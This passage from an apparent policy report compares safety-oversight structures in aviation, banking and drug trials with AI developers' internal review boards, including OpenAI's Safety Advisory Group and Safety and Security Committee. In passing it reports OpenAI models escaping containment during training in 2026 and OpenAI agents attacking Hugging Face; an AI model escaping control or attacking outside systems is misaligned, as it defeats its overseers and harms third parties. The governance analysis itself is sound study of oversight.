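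The ministry also let outsiders check its progress. An external panel audited the new authority in 2012 and asked for a second audit, held in November 2014, to see whether the authority had acted on its advice, according to *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014* (2014). For each recommendation, the 2012 audit set out the original wording, the government's promise, the authority's account of its progress and the panel's comments. An AI developer could publish the same four things at little cost after a serious incident. However, these audits examined whether the ministry had carried out the reforms, which is easier to establish than whether the reforms prevented accidents. Fatal crashes of large military aircraft are too rare for a few years of data to show much.

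### Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers do some of the certification work under its supervision. Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024) describes this arrangement, which is called Organization Designation Authorization. The engineers who do the certification work exercise the FAA's authority, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing managers had also taken over much of the job of choosing and supervising these engineers.

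Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

After an investigation, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. These engineers had expertise and formal authority but lacked independence, and the committee concluded that this conflict of interest had weakened the FAA's oversight.

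Congress responded in 2020 with a law that strengthened the FAA's control over these engineers and ordered a panel of experts to study the manufacturers' safety culture. Boeing reorganised the unit in which its engineers did the FAA's work. The panel reviewed about 4,000 pages of documents and held more than 250 interviews. It reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a plug covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

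Three years after the law, employees who checked Boeing's aircraft still doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation, and the experts described a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers (Koenig, 2024). FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that many employees feared their salary or place in the furlough order could suffer if they openly reported a problem that might delay a delivery or certification. The reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but interference with the engineers continued (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2024). Boeing had changed who supervised the engineers' work for the FAA, but it still controlled their salaries and furloughs.

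A company can also have safety rules that its staff don't know how to use. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the panel found that people at Boeing did not thoroughly understand the company's safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards. Koenig adds that Boeing's safety training and procedures kept changing, which confused employees. OpenAI might have the same problem, because it rewrote its safety rules while applying them to Astra.

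The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing. The FAA agreed with all of them and was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In September 2025 the agency returned some of Boeing's delegated authority, letting it issue final safety certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had taken this work away for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. As of 2026, it is uncertain how far the fears of Boeing's engineers have eased. The best test would be to repeat the panel's interviews, since Boeing could complete every recommendation on paper while engineers still kept quiet to protect their salaries.

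### Risk officers at banks

Inquiries examine organisations that failed, so they can't show how many others had the same structure and avoided disaster. Banks allow a better comparison. Many have a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the company, and some of these officers have more power than others. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested all the banks at about the same time.

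Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a paper they published in a journal the following year, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six measures:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
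- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Pay is a rough but sensible guide to power, since a company seldom gives one of its five largest salaries to an executive with little influence. The risk officer was among the five best paid in only about a fifth of the yearly records. The researchers then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine the six measures into one score without choosing the weights themselves.

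Their main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average daily loss on a bank's shares over the shares' worst 5% of days in a year. For the average bank, this loss was 4.7% a day.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked more directly at reporting lines. They collected data on 372 American banks, but could learn whom the risk officer reported to at only 85 of the larger ones. They measured the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, and its profit over 2007 and 2008 as a share of the money shareholders had in the bank before the crisis.

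| Study | Banks compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Index one standard deviation higher before the crisis | Tail risk, 2007–2008 | 10.6% lower |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Index one standard deviation higher in the previous year | Tail risk, 1995–2010 | 5.4% to 13.2% lower |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the board | Share return over 18 months | 24 percentage points higher |
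| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the chief executive | Share return over 18 months | 28 percentage points lower |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the board | Profit relative to shareholders' equity | 9.5 percentage points higher |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the chief executive | Profit relative to shareholders' equity | 16.6 percentage points lower |

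The tail-risk percentages are relative to the average, so a 13.2% fall would reduce an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days to about 4.1%. That is useful but would not have saved a bank that was about to collapse. The differences between reporting lines look far bigger. The average bank in the smaller sample lost 26% of its share value over the 18 months, so a gap of 24 points could have been the difference between a heavy loss and almost none.

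However, only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. In a group of seven, one bank whose shares did 70 points better than they otherwise would have can raise the average by 10 points. The results kept the same direction when the researchers controlled for different factors, but repeating the analysis with the same 13 banks doesn't add any evidence.

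The poor result for banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive is also odd. Before the crisis, most banks had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer. If reporting to the chief executive only made a risk officer less useful, these banks should have done about as well as the others, not 28 points worse. Having a chief risk officer may have given the six banks false confidence, or they may have been unusual in some other way.

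Aebi and colleagues found no benefit from merely having a risk officer on the executive board. For risk committees, the frequency of meetings seemed to matter. In one analysis, having a committee was associated with a share return 31 percentage points lower, but each meeting in the year was associated with a return about 5 points higher. On those figures, banks with a committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

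#### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers. If so, their caution explains both the officers' power and the smaller losses, and giving a bold bank a strong officer would achieve little. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 5% in a crisis and 50 bold banks each lose 15%, whether or not they have a strong risk officer. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong officer, the banks with strong officers lose 7% on average and the others lose 13%.

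Banks with strong risk officers would lose (40 × 5% + 10 × 15%) / 50 = 7% on average. The others would lose (10 × 5% + 40 × 15%) / 50 = 13%. A researcher who couldn't see which banks were cautious might conclude that strong risk officers had cut losses almost in half.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of such lasting differences. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following decade, and did not strengthen it any faster. The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself in different years, which removes any constant difference in caution between banks. Tail risk was still lower after years when a bank's index was higher, and the 13.2% figure comes from this comparison.

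But a bank can also become more cautious, perhaps because it has a new chief executive, and then strengthen its risk office and sell risky assets in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from the average increase in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. That average should have affected a bank's risk management without reflecting its own attitude to risk. Higher predicted scores also went with lower tail risk. This makes reverse causation a less likely explanation for the whole result, but doesn't rule it out, because banks of similar size may face the same regulators, competitors and changes in business. Ellul and Yerramilli wrote that the two explanations were very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparable test.

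It is also unclear which part of the index matters. Ellul and Yerramilli replaced it with separate measures of the risk officer's relative pay and the board committee's quality, and neither was clearly associated with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. They also found weaker risk management at banks with more financial experts on the board, and suggested that banks substitute one for the other. Minton and colleagues' study of bank directors suggests that expert boards took more risk before the crisis. If so, financial experts on the board would be a poor substitute for strong risk management.

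#### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, provided a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed at banks that already complied and at banks that had to change. Because the law made the second group act, their own caution was less likely to explain any improvement.

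Risk did not clearly fall. In a later version of the study, covering 2005 to 2018, the researchers ran 120 analyses using different measures and methods. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and did not change significantly in the other 83%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). The evidence is stronger for risk committees than for risk officers, because the researchers could also compare banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold for committees. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to do the same for officers.

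These results contradict Ellul and Yerramilli less than they seem to. Dodd-Frank required banks to have a risk officer, whereas their index measured how much power the officer had. The law also required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether officers did so or were qualified. A bank that had never wanted a risk officer could comply by hiring one and still give the officer little to do.

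The post could even encourage risk-taking. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives, financial contracts that can be very risky, after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. An AI developer that appoints a respected safety leader could also take more risks if its product managers started to assume that someone else was now handling the danger.

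The banking evidence therefore offers little support for requiring every AI developer to have a safety leader. It offers more support for giving that leader high rank and a direct line to the board, but that part of the evidence is also the most susceptible to reverse causation.

### What carries over to AI developers

No single industry is a close match for AI. Banks have similar incentives, but the space shuttle is the better technical comparison. It had flown only 113 times when Columbia was lost, and the investigators criticised NASA for running an experimental vehicle as if it were a routine one. Developers who release a new model every few weeks could make the same mistake.

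Separate authority is easier to use when there are agreed standards. NASA had a written requirement that the tank should not shed debris, so everyone could have seen that the shuttle was breaking a rule and asked who had allowed it. People would find it much harder to agree on whether OpenAI had broken its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, so a safety leader with power over waivers would have no definite rule to waive.

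But a developer can write some firm rules before an international standard exists. OpenAI already says that models in training get no live internet access. Without new science or a new law, it could give control of that rule to somebody outside research, who would approve each exception and check that the network enforced it. That person could also decide what counts as an incident. Otherwise a research manager might classify an escape as a configuration error and close the matter. The Columbia board wanted to take the same power away from the shuttle programme.

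The lack of accident records like an airline's is a bigger difficulty. An AI safety leader who wants a delay often has only a few strange results and a judgement about what they mean, which a determined product manager can easily dispute. Poor data also make it hard to tell whether separate authority works. Researchers could measure a bank's tail risk from daily share prices, but no comparable measure exists for an AI developer. Counting incidents could mislead, because a developer with worse monitoring detects a smaller share of them. If one developer has 10 escapes in a year and detects nine, while another has 20 and detects six, the second will look safer.

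In aviation, separate safety authority got much of its force from regulators. The FAA kept the 737 MAX out of American service for about 20 months, regardless of what Boeing's managers wanted. No American regulator certifies AI models before release as the FAA certifies airliners, so a safety leader overruled by the chief executive has no equivalent official to turn to. A developer can give its safety leader a veto, but the same management can usually take it away. Still, the FAA was supervising Boeing when the company's engineers failed to pass on what they knew, and bank supervisors did not prevent the financial crisis. A regulator that depends on the company for information may learn of a danger too late.

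AI safety researchers have no professional licence, but this difference from other fields is probably smaller than it first appears. Aircraft mechanics and the doctors on the boards that monitor medical trials can lose their licences, which gives them a reason to refuse an improper order and a standard to cite when they do. But chief risk officers don't need a licence either, and the British government set up a separate regulator for military aviation even though it rejected a Nimrod recommendation to create a professional body for safety experts.

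## How internal safety review boards work and where they fail

If the chief executive overrules a safety leader, the leader has no regulator to appeal to, so a lot depends on the company's internal review boards. A board's charter, the rules that set it up, is a better guide to its power than its name. The charter should specify what triggers a review, what evidence the board sees, who its members are and who appoints them. It should also specify whether the board can veto a decision or only advise, what records it keeps and who can overrule it.

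A weakness in one part of a review board's setup can cancel out strengths in the others. A board with a veto can't use it on a model that nobody sends for review. Experienced members may approve a poor safeguard if the report they receive leaves out the test it failed. A chief executive who can replace the members every year may get favorable decisions without having to overrule the board.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

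Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must review any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. This means a review may be due even without a new model, such as when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an old model (train it further on their own data) or when a small update turns out to be far more capable than expected.

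The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, so a product manager shouldn't be able to avoid review by calling a big change a minor update. But the group can rule only on cases that someone brings to it.

The group works mainly from reports that OpenAI's own staff write. In the first version of the framework, in 2023, OpenAI assigned the Preparedness team to summarise the latest evidence for the group. The company has since divided that team's work among senior staff, who presumably write the reports now. Members can ask for deeper tests or an outside opinion, but they must first suspect that something is missing. OpenAI also wants their recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. That is sensible when an extra monitor would work as well as a six-week delay, but it also gives members a reason to choose the monitor when nobody knows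 whether it would work.

Control over appointments may be the group's biggest weakness. OpenAI's leadership appoints every member and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. The chair, who makes any final decision for the group, is also expected to rotate. OpenAI says it wants fresh views alongside experienced members. That is reasonable, but a chief executive could also drop a persistent objector without sacking anyone. Three-year terms, or appointment by a committee of the board, would provide fresh views with less of this risk.

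The group can't even delay a decision, since leadership may decide without it. The framework could have required leadership to wait for the group's advice except in emergencies, for which it already has a fast track. That exception would address a company's reasonable concern that a slow committee would hold up an urgent repair to a dangerous model.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasons. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits on sensitive information. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but the framework contains no promise to tell the public when leadership rejects the group's advice. This matters because a group that leaders have never overruled might be giving excellent advice or recommending only what it expects them to accept.

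OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework usefully requires the company to record why it accepts a model's risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, if OpenAI accepts an agent's ability to break into computers because the agent can't reach the internet, the record should make it obvious that a change to the network requires a new review.

In December 2025 OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). The council was to be advisory, so it could not veto OpenAI's decisions.

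### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is much stronger on paper, but it began badly. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, weeks after the Superalignment team ended, and Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead it. OpenAI also appointed Madry, Weng and other technical leaders. The committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safety processes over 90 days, so the chief executive and his managers would be reviewing their own work.

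That September the board turned it into a committee of directors that didn't include Altman. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Quartz reported that the committee could approve the risk assessments OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model.

The committee's main powers date from a board resolution of the same month. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have opposed the restructuring, but each agreed not to in return for commitments. OpenAI kept the committee's main powers and wrote them into its agreements with the two attorneys general.

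Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained a commitment that OpenAI's safety committee would stay with the nonprofit and could halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair cannot be a director of the commercial company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

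The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) goes further by requiring a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general must receive the contract promptly and be given advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, whereas it could rewrite the Preparedness Framework far more easily. A San Francisco court would settle disputes about the memorandum.

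The framework, which is six months older than the memorandum, describes the committee differently. It says the committee has "visibility" into OpenAI's processes and can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The difference matters most when directors are busy or unsure. If they can only reverse a release, the model may reach the public while they are still reading the report, whereas requiring their approval first keeps it inside the company until they act. But the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", so the contract may have changed little.

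The extent of the committee's authority over training is also unclear. The California memorandum covers safety practices in development and deployment, and lets the committee require measures "up to and including" halting a release. That probably allows it to demand better containment during training. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run, which matters because the OpenAI models that escaped in July and September 2026 had not been released.

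Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the original plan, counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement, partly because of the power to halt a release. The campaigners still thought the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Weissman, a more sceptical critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its own researchers raised the concerns. Evidence that the committee had stopped a release management wanted would be a stronger response to Weissman.

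At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but this power is a weak check if directors would have to remove themselves. Delaware therefore required at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet Delaware's condition. California's slightly different condition, in a memorandum signed in October 2025, refers to a "current" director and could mean that somebody already on the nonprofit's board had to leave the company's board.

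Christiano has a background in AI safety research that few directors have. He also worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he knows the company but is not a complete outsider. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. A director who writes this on joining seems unlikely to approve every proposal.

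Even so, he and his colleagues depend on other people to tell them what is happening. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". If they are right, a part-time director needs a way to hear from those people without going through their managers.

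### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic gives its main reviewing role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is quicker than using a committee and makes it clear who is responsible. But one person can miss problems that others would notice, and the two officers so far have also helped run Anthropic's research or technology. Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had to tell its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision to go ahead before acting on it, but did not have to wait for their agreement.

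Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with Christiano among its first trustees. The trustees own no shares in the company, choose their own successors and gradually gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. To stop a model's launch, they would have to elect directors who would pressure the chief executive or replace him, and the model could easily launch before that happened. Anthropic also designed the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

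At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council concentrates on extreme risks from very capable systems. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework listed both, along with a compliance council at Google, as bodies that might approve its response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. The framework didn't specify which council would act in a given case, who appointed the members or who could overrule them, all of which someone would need to know before relying on any of the councils to stop a launch.

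Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, has staff assess the model and document the risk, but leaves decisions about high-risk models to senior executives or their delegates. Microsoft and OpenAI have also shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies.

| Body | Relation to management | Strongest power on paper | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
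| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints it | Recommends release or stronger safeguards | Leadership can decide without it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit | Halts a release | Relies on the company for information |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior executive | Approves development and deployment | One person, with another senior job |
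| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside the company | Elects a majority of directors | Can't stop a model directly |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Mostly senior staff | Approve the response to a dangerous capability | Unclear which council decides |
| Microsoft's executives | They are the management | Decide on release | No separate reviewer has to agree |

The table leaves out informal influence. A respected chair of the Safety Advisory Group might change more decisions than a committee that has a veto but is reluctant to use it.

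### An invented example of a second opinion

A second reviewer is useful only if they catch what the safety leader missed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader misses 20% of unsafe releases and a reviewer who can veto a release also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, only 4% of unsafe releases get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

But reviewers often have the same blind spots as the people they review, because they read the same reports or learned the same methods. Suppose the leader and the reviewer each miss 20% of unsafe releases, and the reviewer misses 60% of those the leader missed. Then 12% of unsafe releases get past both (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), three times the 4% that would get past if their mistakes were independent. If the two always make the same mistakes, the review catches nothing the leader missed, and 20% get through.

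Giving both the leader and an independent reviewer a veto can delay safe releases. If each wrongly objects to 10% of them, independently, then 19% are held up (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). A company may find that hard to accept and make the reviewer an adviser instead. If the leader then acts on only half of the reviewer's objections, the reviewer still notices 80% of what the leader missed but stops only 40% of it.

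| Reviewer | Unsafe releases that go ahead | Safe releases held up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Independent, with a veto | 4% | 19% |
| Shares most of the leader's blind spots, with a veto | 12% | 10% to 19% |
| Always agrees with the leader | 20% | 10% |
| Independent, but the leader follows half the objections | 12% | 14.5% |

An independent adviser whom the leader ignores half the time therefore prevents as many unsafe releases as a reviewer who has a veto but overlooks most of the same risks as the leader. A developer may gain less than it expects from giving its internal board a veto if it keeps filling the board with the safety leader's colleagues.

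These figures also suggest ways to improve reviews without creating a new department. A developer could ask the reviewer to write down a judgement before seeing the leader's, or to read the raw test records as well as the summary, though the records take much longer to read. It could also choose one member from another field, such as nuclear safety, who would at least make different mistakes from the others.

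Simply adding people's judgements together overstates the benefit of review if a leader who knows that someone else will check becomes less careful, as may happen. Suppose the leader's misses rise from 20% to 30% of unsafe releases, and the reviewer, who shares most of the leader's blind spots, misses 60% of those. Then 18% of unsafe releases go undetected (0.3 × 0.6), only slightly fewer than the 20% a careful leader would miss alone.

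### Committees that monitor drug trials

Medicine has a well-developed kind of independent review. In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. A data monitoring committee looks at the results during the trial and recommends whether to continue. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the outcome. A separate statistician prepares the comparisons between the two groups for the committee, and the company paying for the trial doesn't see them.

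This confidentiality protects the committee's judgement as well as the data, because a company that doesn't know the interim results can't press the committee to read them favourably. An AI developer couldn't copy this exactly, since its own staff run most of the tests, but it could keep some tests secret from the people training the model. They then couldn't train the model to pass those tests, and only the testers and the review board would see the scores at first.

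The committee and the company also agree in advance on what would justify stopping, because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false success. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers declare success if they see a result so extreme that it would arise by chance only 5% of the time. If they check once, they have a 5% chance of a false success. If they check five times as the data build up, the chance is about 14%. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence early on and close to the usual standard at the end.

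AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model, adjust it and test it again. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test each time, and the adjustments don't make it any safer. After five independent attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A board that sees only the final pass would be misled. It needs to know how many times the model failed, and ideally the developer would set the number of attempts in advance.

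OpenAI was still rewriting its standard while it judged Astra, although it had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. A monitoring committee that changed its stopping rule after seeing the results would have to explain why. OpenAI was adding safeguards rather than removing them, but the people revising the standard knew which model it would apply to first.

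The best-known success of these committees is probably the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death, and most expected the drugs to save lives. In 1989 the trial's monitoring board found more deaths among patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than among those on placebo, and the researchers stopped giving them. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

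There is less evidence on how well these committees perform overall. Successes like this one don't show how often committees miss a danger or stop a good trial too soon. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that were not stopped early. The stopped trials exaggerated the benefit, whether or not they had a formal stopping rule. On average, where the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by 20%, the stopped trials would have shown a cut of about 43%. Some exaggeration is expected because a trial is more likely to stop early when luck has made the treatment look good. The study covers only stopping for benefit, so it isn't evidence against stopping a trial when patients are being harmed.

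The committees usually have no veto. They make a recommendation, and the company or the trial's leaders decide. Ignoring it is risky, though, because regulators, ethics boards and medical journals may ask about it later. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board was concerned that the company had used outdated figures, and told both AstraZeneca and a US government health institute. The institute made the concern public the next day, and AstraZeneca soon published a revised figure of 76%.

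The Safety Advisory Group is also advisory, but its members work for OpenAI, and the Preparedness Framework gives them no right to take a dispute to an outside body. OpenAI could partly address this by letting the group's chair go directly to the Safety and Security Committee whenever leadership rejects a recommendation.

### A Microsoft test in India

The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review powerful OpenAI models before Microsoft or OpenAI deployed them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had done this without the board's approval.

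Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology. After looking into it, the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It said the board approved the tests later. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the missed review from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

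The process failed at the point where a review should have started. Microsoft went ahead without asking the Deployment Safety Board, so the board's expertise and independence made no difference. Approval afterwards was a poor substitute because users had already used the model. The test was small and no serious harm from it is known, which may be why the companies treated it as a minor matter. But a review that people can skip when the risk seems small works only if they judge that risk correctly before anyone has checked it.

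A technical lock would be more reliable than a rule. A developer could make its systems require a code from the review board before anyone can connect a new model to a public product. The lock would inconvenience engineers and need an emergency override, but every use of the override would leave a record. OpenAI's current framework relies more on people. Any employee can report a possible violation, and the company promises to investigate. Someone did speak up about the test in India, but only after it had begun.

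### The removal of Sam Altman

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, Altman allegedly told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If this is accurate, the board got more reliable information from the documents than from its chief executive.

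By the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had compiled about 70 pages of memos about Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drawing on internal messages and personnel records. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, he sent the material to other directors in disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever told him in a video meeting with every director except Brockman, who soon lost his own board seat and then resigned from the company. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid", but OpenAI declined to say about what. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Toner and two of the others who had voted to remove him left the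 board.

Both sides have denied that Altman's firing was simply a dispute over AI safety, though people often describe it that way. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023). She gave a fuller account in 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and she accused Altman of withholding information for years, giving the board inaccurate information on several occasions, and not telling it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In her account, the problem was that the board couldn't oversee anything, including safety, without reliable information.

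OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and had not attributed the removal to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. When Toner spoke out that May, Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive for reasons unrelated to a particular product and still be unable to judge his products' safety.

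The old board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It failed because staff and investors could undo its decision by leaving, and no charter gives directors the power to prevent that. Secrecy made this worse, because employees had jobs and shares at stake, many of them liked the chief executive, and the board gave them only one vague sentence of explanation. The directors may have had legal reasons for saying so little, but they might have won some support by showing senior staff a written record of specific incidents.

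The board's main power, dismissing the chief executive, was also too severe for most of the problems it might have addressed. Directors will hesitate to sack a chief executive over one missed review, so small lapses may accumulate until the directors do something drastic. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release is easier to use, because it neither removes the chief executive nor endangers the company, and staff who would revolt over a dismissal would probably accept a month's delay.

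Some people who know OpenAI well doubt that any structure will constrain its leaders. IBTimes UK quotes one critic, a former researcher, who complained that Altman built arrangements that looked constraining "on paper" and later manoeuvred around them. The 2025 agreements should be harder to manoeuvre around than the old board was, since two state officials are watching and one agreement names a court. But an attorney general is unlikely to learn that managers have softened a report unless someone inside the company says so.

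### What governance ratings measure

Two nonprofits rate how developers manage risk. SaferAI, a French group, scores companies on how they identify, measure and reduce risk and on who is responsible for it. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated none of them better than "weak". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range.

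SaferAI and the institute agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead and that no developer is doing well. But SaferAI ranked Google DeepMind below Meta, while the institute ranked it well above. Such differences are unsurprising, since raters must decide how much weight to give a published policy relative to, say, a record of sharing test results.

Both rely heavily on what companies disclose and on the institute's survey of them. A developer could therefore raise its score by publishing the charter of a weak review board, while a developer with a strong but secret board would get little credit. The incentive to publish is still useful, because outsiders can't criticise a charter they haven't seen.

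High scores for policies don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. OpenAI shared the top grade in the institute's index, a C+, about seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody could have predicted the attack from that grade. One attack doesn't show that the grades are worthless, because a company with worse policies might have suffered more attacks or failed to notice them. To rate the review boards themselves, SaferAI or the institute would need figures that developers could easily supply, such as how many releases each board reviewed in a year, how often it objected and how often management went ahead anyway.

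## Outside assessors, legal duties and protection for staff who object

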